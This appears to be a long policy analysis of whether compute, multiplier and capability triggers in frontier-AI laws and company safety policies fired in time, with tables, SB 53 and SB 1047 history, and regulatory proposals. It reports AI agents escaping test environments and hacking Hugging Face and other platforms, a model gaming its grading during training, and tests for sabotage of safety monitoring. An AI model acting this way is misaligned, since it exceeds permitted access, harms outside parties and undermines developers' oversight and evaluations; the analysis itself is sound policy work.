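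Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in 2025 and called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. According to IT之家, McCandlish now thinks that this threshold alone could miss quite capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Anthropic now recommends a lower threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The disclosure is more credible because companies seldom volunteer evidence that a law should cover more of their own products.

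The statement is still vague. McCandlish gave no figure for any model, and "most" could be largely the small, cheap models that every company releases alongside its flagship. The important claim is that some frontier models were below the threshold, but McCandlish did not name them. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above 10^26, with Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5 below it.

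McCandlish also did not explain how the compute was counted. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. It is still unclear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. Either could move a total across a threshold. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic had three unreleased models in internal use or testing between August and November 2026, and the most recent was considerably more capable than any model it sold.

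If Nesov has placed the models correctly, the 10^26 threshold has missed at least one model that its own developer considered potentially dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its level 3 safeguards against biological weapons, and had trouble ruling out that the model had crossed its research threshold. At 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, so Hooker's objection to compute as a proxy applies here. The model would be well above the EU's threshold.

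### The Hugging Face case

In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold of SB 53, a state law in force since January, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Yet the incident looked like the kind of event the law was written for.

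A "reporting threshold" could mean either of two conditions. The law applies only to frontier models, so the model behind the agents must have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. The event must also qualify as a critical safety incident, and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
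- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

National Law Review describes a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying on the compute threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the law. That may be right, but the model was OpenAI's, and McCandlish also says that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

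The definition of an incident would probably have excluded the case anyway. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from this breach of a company's computers, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the deception clause might have applied. An agent that escapes a test environment may well have deceived its developer, but the state would also have to accept that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

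Governor Newsom's response supports this reading. In an executive order of 18 September, he asked state agencies how to expand the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He would have had little reason to ask for this if the compute threshold had been the only obstacle.

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, but its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The older bill would probably have missed the Hugging Face case too if the compute threshold kept it out of SB 53, but might well have covered it if the reason was SB 53's definition of an incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho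 that the original draft should have stood.

Lawmakers had also narrowed SB 53. An earlier draft covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, but amendments in September 2025 excluded them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The compute threshold then determined which individual models the law covered. OpenAI was still subject to the law, because GPT-4.5 almost certainly made it a frontier developer. The state could therefore require a safety framework from the company, but the law did not require the company to report this event.

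This gap is serious because SB 53 relies heavily on information. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A regulator would want to know about an escape that injures nobody before a worse one happens.

The California review that McCandlish cited is probably the expert report that the governor's office released on 18 November. The office said the report followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The governor says the report recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown. It also proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. Lowering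 the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring more models under SB 53, but a similar breach could still go unreported unless the definition of an incident is also widened.

### The multiplier's record at Anthropic

There is much less evidence about scale-up multipliers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their multipliers but said little about when a model reached one. Anthropic's model reports provide the clearest cases, and they let readers follow the fourfold rule from its adoption in September 2023 to its removal in February 2026.

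| Model | Released | Full tests required? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Yes, as the first major model under the policy | Level 2 safeguards remained |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No, less than 4x | Anthropic ran tests anyway; level 2 remained |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes, as a substantially stronger model | Level 2 remained, with a warning about the next model |
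| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes, as a new generation | Level 3 safeguards introduced |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No, less than 4x and less than six months | Anthropic ran some tests anyway; level 3 remained |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most awkward case for the rule. It outperformed Claude 3 Opus on most published benchmarks, but Anthropic calculated that the gain was worth less than a 4x increase in effective compute, so the rule did not require the full set of tests. The available evidence suggests that skipping them would have been safe, since Anthropic tested the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight months later and still found level 2 safeguards sufficient.

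The tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the best evidence in the rule's favour. Anthropic tested six versions from different points in development to see how risky abilities changed. It concluded that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need level 3 safeguards, and three months later Opus 4 did. Testing at an intermediate scale had given a useful early warning, as the multiplier was meant to ensure. The small releases between generations also caused no obvious trouble. Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4, the last model to have had the full tests, so the baseline did not rise between full tests.

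A fourfold rule based on raw compute would have worked much worse than one based on effective compute, though only Anthropic could calculate effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The next two tests would then have been due at 6.4 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, so at most one of those tests would have applied to them in more than two years of rapid progress. Epoch AI's estimate is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high to change this result much.

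Besides the three-day delay and the missing elicitation techniques, Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 review that staff had replaced some of the placeholder tests named in the policy. The policy was unclear about how and where to record such a change.

None of these failures involved the multiplier itself. The late tests missed a calendar deadline, and Anthropic has not disclosed any case in which it let a model's effective compute grow more than fourfold without testing it. That record is good, but it relies on Anthropic's own account, because the company did not publish its effective compute figures.

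Anthropic's failure to establish the sixfold buffer in one domain was more serious than the late tests, because the fourfold step relied on that buffer for timely warning. Later results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model, suggest that the company was right to consider the risk minimal, but the buffer was supposed to provide that assurance before Anthropic trained such a model.

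## Did the capability triggers fire in time?

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a capability threshold. Each had the new safeguards running on the day it released the model. That is a good record, but it doesn't show whether earlier models had already crossed the same thresholds unnoticed, or whether the safeguards were needed.

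### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic chose the stronger level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model would need them. It made this decision after Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below the threshold in February 2025 but improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice with them.

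The test results for Opus 4, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, were mixed.

| Test | Level of concern | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | 5x the score without the model; 2.8x or less is acceptable | 2.53x |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 80%; below 50% is reassuring | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 80%; below 50% is reassuring | 72% within five attempts |
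| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 |
| Laboratory knowledge benchmark | Human level on all four parts | Three of four |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that also avoids detection | Not achieved |

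The planning trial's result was within the range Anthropic considered acceptable, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the knowledge questions. But it scored above Anthropic's threshold for requiring level 3 on one virology task, and expert testers found substantially more risk in parts of the process.

The trigger did distinguish between models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, found that it multiplied scores in the planning trial by only 1.70, and judged that it did not need level 3.

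The safeguards were ready on release day, but the new real-time classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, while the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. For the other three, Anthropic relied mainly on older measures, such as training the model to refuse. The security upgrade was broader. Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it hard to copy a very large file of weights unnoticed.

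Anthropic said it would keep studying whether Opus 4 needed level 3, and might remove the protections if not. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this later model, from April 2026, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. If so, the Opus 4 protections came about eleven months before the first probable crossing in this record, though Anthropic had reworded the threshold in the meantime.

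*CB Threat Models*, from the same outside summary, reports that Mythos Preview did not cross the higher threshold for novel weapons. The model tended to propose overcomplicated experiments and could not reliably distinguish workable plans from unworkable ones. These are expert judgements of the quality of its advice, and are harder to repeat than a test score.

### OpenAI's ratings in biology and cybersecurity

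OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

The decision did not follow a sudden jump in capability. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored higher than any other model tested at fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, but still below the median expert. It improved most clearly on tasks that required finding and combining obscure sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions of this kind, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought its mistakes could still delay a moderately skilled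 attacker by months.

OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that several small steps could together cross the threshold. This is the right way to treat gradual progress, for the same reason that a multiplier needs a fixed baseline. It also means the trigger may have fired late. OpenAI had published its assessment of o3 three months earlier, and outside testers found o3 and ChatGPT Agent about equally capable on tasks that did not depend on gathering many sources. If ChatGPT Agent was over the threshold, o3 may have been very close to it or already over it, without the same safeguards.

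The tests were imperfect. During one set of biology tests, ChatGPT Agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores fell below o3's. The testers noticed, but a similar fault in a less closely watched test could have made a dangerous model look safe.

*Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

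GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a benchmark for each skill, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three.

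OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than attacking a well-defended network. For example, the simulated networks had no active defenders. The company therefore concluded only that it could not rule out a High rating. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was more definite in public, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

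The previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on the consistency benchmark, and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so if both models faced the same set, the difference was about three attempts out of 102. The two models scored the same on the benchmark for finding weaknesses. They may have differed more in the simulated attacks, but these scores suggest that GPT-5.2-Codex was nearly as dangerous as its successor. A model just below the pass mark should probably get some of the same safeguards as one that passes.

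In November 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had monitors ready to detect suspicious requests and send the riskiest to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills (OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*). It also offered verified defenders fuller access. OpenAI later extended these safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to have them.

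OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for advanced biology and hacking skills before releasing it in April 2026 (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026)). In September it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, seven months after it first rated a model High in that category. The Critical level calls for safeguards during development, so safeguards that were ready only at Astra's release would have been late.

### Google DeepMind's early alerts

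In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model on record to reach one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which are set below its critical levels. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also reached this threshold, which covers cybersecurity. Google put mitigations in place and tested more often, but none of these models reached the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

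The alert has therefore given a long warning, but once it is on, it does not show how far models still are from the critical level. In August 2025, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on Google's benchmark of key hacking skills. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. Google had also written 13 harder challenges by then, and the model could not complete any of them from start to finish. Without these, Google would have had little evidence of how much further the model had to go.

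Google reported a biology alert that it later withdrew. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, Google judged that the model's knowledge of some stages of making weapons was sufficient to reach the early alert, and that further study was needed to determine whether it had reached the critical level. Google released the model with extra filters, monitoring of use and penalties for abusive accounts, based on an internal safety case. Google's security already met the standard required at the critical level.

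By November, Google had finished the study and concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). This is one of the few cases in which a developer later reported whether its precaution had been necessary.

The same report found that Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the biology alert, although it was better than Deep Think on one laboratory benchmark and about equal on another. Google had revised its framework in September to put more weight on the extra harm a model would cause in the real world, and red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave instructions detailed enough to act on. Google kept the mitigations even though the model did not meet the alert. The new approach may well be more accurate, but the alert went away because Google changed the measure, so somebody who followed only the alerts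 would have wrongly concluded that the models had become less able.

Google released its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. Riley (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, that defenders would get it first. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*, so defenders had a head start of about two weeks at most. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers critical levels, the newer "tracked" levels, and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. The staged release alone does not show that Argon crossed a critical level, since Google had already restricted models that had only met an alert.

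### The AI research threshold

Anthropic had more trouble judging whether its models could automate AI research. In May 2025, it gave Opus 4 two quick tests of whether a model could do software tasks that take an expert several hours. Opus 4 failed one, solving an average of 16.6 out of 42 problems when it needed more than half. It passed the other, and Anthropic retired that test because it could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic still had a convincing reason to consider the model below the research threshold, because all the researchers it surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

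This evidence weakened over the following months. By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, along with its judgement that the model had not crossed the threshold.

If that judgement was wrong, the immediate harm was probably small, because Anthropic already had the required security and the sabotage report covered much of what the required written case would have covered. The greater harm was to the credibility of a trigger that now depended on subjective assessments.

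Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and reached the top of many of the remaining tests. Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but this conclusion relied more on judgement. Anthropic again found that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold, and said the model was not close to replacing its research staff. By mid-July, METR already thought a crossing was plausible, and in November Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed.

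The other two companies had reported lower results. Gemini 3 Pro was well below Google's alert for AI research in November 2025, and OpenAI judged in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High in self-improvement. Both results are old for this field. On the related question of sabotage, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

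Anthropic's declaration came nine months after its public warning about Opus 4.6. That should have been enough time to prepare, but preparing was hard while the company and its evaluators still disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

### The government interventions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

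Compute thresholds are unlikely to explain why Anthropic's models became unacceptable and then, after 19 days, acceptable again. The federal 10^26 threshold had ended along with President Biden's order, and California's law requires disclosure but doesn't let the state withdraw a model. A finished model's training compute also cannot fall, so a compute threshold alone could not explain why the models became acceptable again.

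The models' abilities may well have worried officials, but the decision to act was discretionary. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what ability, if any, would lead to another withdrawal, or what changed before 1 July. Officials may have found a danger that Anthropic's tests missed, which would be the most important miss by a capability trigger so far. Otherwise, the withdrawal was an expensive false alarm. A published threshold would have let outsiders judge which it was.

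### Late reports and weaker safeguards elsewhere

A developer may test a model on time but publish the results late. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it had not yet published a model card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, at least two weeks after people began using the model, and left the dangerous-capability results for a later report. This was the model that first met the cybersecurity alert. Fortune also reports that OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release.

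xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, at least three weeks after the model's July release. That is the date of the latest update, so an earlier version may have existed.

Some developers had published too little testing for outsiders to check whether a capability trigger had been met. By July 2025, only Anthropic among seven leading developers had reported a trial of how much its model helped people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that at least two of the seven had reported no tests for biological risks, while Meta gave minimal details and no figures. These developers may have run tests privately.

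Models with downloadable weights also limit what one company's safeguards can achieve. If DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-5 in biology, OpenAI's filters kept that level of help from the public for only about four months, from August to December 2025. Those months may have been useful, but any lasting protection would have to come from other measures, such as screening DNA orders.

In other cases, the harm came before release, so a trigger tied to release would have fired too late. The Hugging Face break-in began in a testing environment, so safeguards on customer use could not have prevented it. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others write that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

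### How much warning the triggers gave

The table shows the time from the first public warning in this record to the date the developer applied safeguards or declared the threshold met. It cannot show true lead times because nobody knows when each model became dangerous.

| Threshold and model | First public warning | Safeguards or declaration | Interval | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
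| Anthropic, biological weapons: Claude Opus 4 | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI, High in biology: ChatGPT Agent | Unclear; earlier models "on the cusp" | July 2025 | Unknown | Not ruled out |
| Google DeepMind, biology: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025, at release | August 2025 | None | Not ruled out, then ruled out by November |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex | November 2025 | February 2026 | About 3 months | Not ruled out |
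| Anthropic, automated AI research | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 months | Met, on a forecast |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity: Astra | August 2026 | September 2026 | About 1 month | Reached |

Three months seems to be enough to prepare filters and monitoring if the developer has already begun work on them, as Anthropic had. It is much too short to build security against the most capable state hackers. The intervals also depend on when companies chose to make their announcements. For example, OpenAI may have known about Astra's abilities long before August, which would have given its staff more time than the table shows.

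It is even harder to establish whether the safeguards prevented any harm. Suppose that the chance of somebody using a model in a catastrophic biological attack is 2% a year without safeguards and 0.2% with them. The chance of a year without an attack is then 98% without safeguards and 99.8% with them, so one such year is almost no evidence either way. Only after about 38 consecutive years without an attack would that record be even twice as likely with safeguards as without them.

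The same lack of evidence makes false alarms hard to count. If no attacker succeeds with Opus 4, the classifiers may have stopped one, the model may never have been dangerous enough, or nobody may have tried. Ho and Berg also ask whether companies' biology tests measure the real risk that an amateur could make a weapon.

Better experiments can answer part of that question. Google cites early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared beginners doing physical laboratory work using language models with others who had only the internet. Such trials can test whether a model gives practical help as well as good written answers, but they cannot measure how many would-be attackers gave up after a model refused to help.

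## Would a combination of triggers work better?

In the most common proposal for combining triggers, a measure that is available early and easy to obtain, such as training compute, determines which models are tested, and the test results determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler, Transformer, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) all recommend this design.

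### One model through two stages

Suppose a company plans to train a model called Heron, with 300 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the law's screening threshold of 10^25. The company therefore notifies the regulator before training begins, which leaves several months to find testers. During training, it runs automated question sets on unfinished versions of Heron for early warning. Specialists then test a version of the finished model that does not refuse requests, using the tools a real attacker might use.

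The specialists can't rule out that Heron would help a novice make a biological weapon, but its hacking skills are well below the threshold. The company therefore adds biology filters, tightens security for the weights, asks outsiders to try to defeat the filters, and releases the model. It doesn't have to restrict programmers, which it might have had to do if the law had based safeguards on compute alone.

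A year later, a smaller company trains a model called Wren. Methods have become ten times as efficient, so Wren matches Heron in biology with only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the screen, so the company notifies nobody, no specialist examines the model, and the public gets it without filters.

Better tests would not have helped with Wren, because nobody ran the tests on it. If a screen flags 80% of dangerous models for testing and the tests detect 90% of those, the combination catches 72%. Perfect tests would raise that only to 80%.

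A compute screen can also miss models whose main weakness is poor protection. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's models fall below California's threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Heron's results could help the regulator catch Wren. Once the regulator knows that 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP was enough for a dangerous ability, it can estimate how much compute a later model will need for the same ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, and the screen will still work. If it falls tenfold, it will be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the screen will already be too high.

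The regulator could also require a quick automated test of smaller models. Suppose 200 models a year fall below the screen. Full tests at $1 million each would cost $200 million. A quick biology test at $10,000 each would cost $2 million, and full tests for one model in twenty would add $10 million. The total of $12 million would be a reasonable price for catching Wren, though a quick test could raise many false alarms.

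### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

Lawmakers can also combine several measures in the screen. The effect depends on whether a model must meet all of them or just one. In this invented example, compute flags 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a second measure flags 70% and 20%, and their errors are independent.

| Screen | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
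| Compute alone | 80% | 30% |
| Other measure alone | 70% | 20% |
| Compute or the other measure | 94% | 44% |
| Compute and the other measure | 56% | 6% |

Real measures tend to be wrong in the same cases, so combining them would change the results less than this. An "or" rule would still reduce misses, and an "and" rule would still reduce false alarms.

California's SB 1047 switched from joining its triggers with "or" to joining them with "and". Its early draft covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations or performed like a model that was. The revised bill, according to the forum post *SB 1047 is weakened*, required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. It could no longer have caught an efficient model like Wren, as the early draft could have. The cost condition would also have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

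The EU's stricter rules now cover models that exceed its compute threshold or that the European Commission designates, even if they fall below the threshold. California's full duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold.

### A lower threshold for large developers

In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

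The framework combines several kinds of trigger. Compute and money determine which developers it covers. A developer must publish a new system card for any model "materially more capable" than those it has already deployed. The government can then restrict a model based on an assessment of the remaining risk.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that also used 10^25. David Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that rich companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules could strengthen the companies already in the lead, EconoTimes reports.

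Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is far below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models. But a model trained with much less compute can still be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with level 3 safeguards, although Nesov estimates that it took only a fourteenth as much compute as the leading models.

His point about small firms is a good objection to a law that applies full duties at 10^25 regardless of a developer's size. It is weaker against the June framework, which exempts developers below both financial limits. Some startups would outgrow the exemption. One whose AI revenue started at $20 million and tripled every year would pass $500 million in three years, but by then it could probably afford an outside evaluation.

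### A threshold that follows the largest model

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning suggest how a threshold indexed to the largest model might work. The regulator would identify the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the threshold at the start of each period, but it might change during a long training run.

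To forecast how many models each rule would cover, the researchers assumed total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release and divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

Kumar and Manning give running totals for the fixed thresholds but yearly counts for the moving one. For comparison, the table shows approximate yearly counts for the fixed thresholds, calculated by subtracting the previous year's median forecast from each year's.

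| New models caught | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's compute | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The moving threshold gives the regulator a steady workload, while the number of new models above 10^25 more than doubles in three years. However, the forecasts are uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 35 models for the moving threshold in 2028. When the researchers checked their method against 2020 to 2023, the true counts fell within its intervals, but this is a weak check because they had used data from the same years to build it.

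A regulator with a steady workload may still be examining the wrong models. If the largest model now uses 10^27 FLOP, a moving threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26, the same as California's current threshold. The moving rule would therefore miss the same models as California's does today, and more as the largest training runs grew.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. Because a moving threshold rises over time, it is better for finding unfamiliar abilities in the largest models than known ones in smaller models.

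### Measuring the developer instead of the model

Revenue and research spending are easier to check than training compute, because companies already keep audited accounts. A law based on these measures could also cover all of a company's models, which matters now that a leading developer's most capable model may not come from its largest training run.

The table applies three rules to invented companies. The last column covers any developer that exceeds either of Anthropic's financial limits, whatever its compute.

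| Company | AI revenue | Research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | California's full duties | Anthropic's framework | Developer's size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm with efficient models | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory with few sales | $50 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm with excellent biology data | $50 million | $200 million | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No |

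Anthropic's spending condition would cover the well-funded laboratory that California's revenue test leaves out. But Anthropic also requires 10^25 FLOP, which leaves out the established firm. A test based only on company size would cover that firm, but also large companies that sell AI services without training powerful models. Adding a much lower compute minimum, such as 10^24 FLOP, could exclude most of those companies and keep the established firm.

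None of the rules catches the small biology firm, even though its model may be the most dangerous of the three.

### Designation by a regulator

A regulator that can designate individual models for stricter measures could cover the biology firm. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists criteria for doing this, including a model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. No single measure has to be right, and a developer that stays just below the compute threshold could still have its model designated.

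The developer also can't be sure in advance that the law will apply to it. Designation therefore does badly on the criteria in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* of early notice, simplicity and outside verification, and it lets officials favour or punish particular companies. The unexplained withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows why developers might worry about such treatment.

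Designation therefore works better as a backup to a fixed rule than as a replacement. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal. The fixed rule still needs updating, because designation corrects only one model at a time. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) warned in 2025 that a fixed threshold could come to cover some models unnecessarily while missing others that it should cover.

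### Who tests, and who can stop a release?

A good screen is of little use if the developer can choose a lenient tester or ignore the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for federal rules in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release, while Anthropic's proposal lets the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

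Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would first test their own models. Within six months of the law passing, they would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review. The government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random to prevent developers from picking the most lenient.

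According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the October draft bill was weaker. It let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, sets standards or licensing requirements for evaluators.

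The draft bill also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

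CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that under the Bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This test would probably not have allowed action against Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had only failed to rule out that the model was dangerous. Such a strict test is defensible for ordering a model's withdrawal, which is expensive and disruptive. But doubt about whether a model is dangerous should be enough to require filters or further tests, as it was under Anthropic's own policy.

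Court review protects developers against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's June framework suggested ways to make it faster, such as letting temporary restrictions take effect immediately and lapse unless a court upheld them. This seems a better compromise than requiring officials to win a full case while the public is already using the model.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research. But it would have replaced state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the tests became outdated, Congress would have to act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

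### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

Testers also need a reason to set a capability threshold at one level rather than another. Koessler and colleagues propose starting with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

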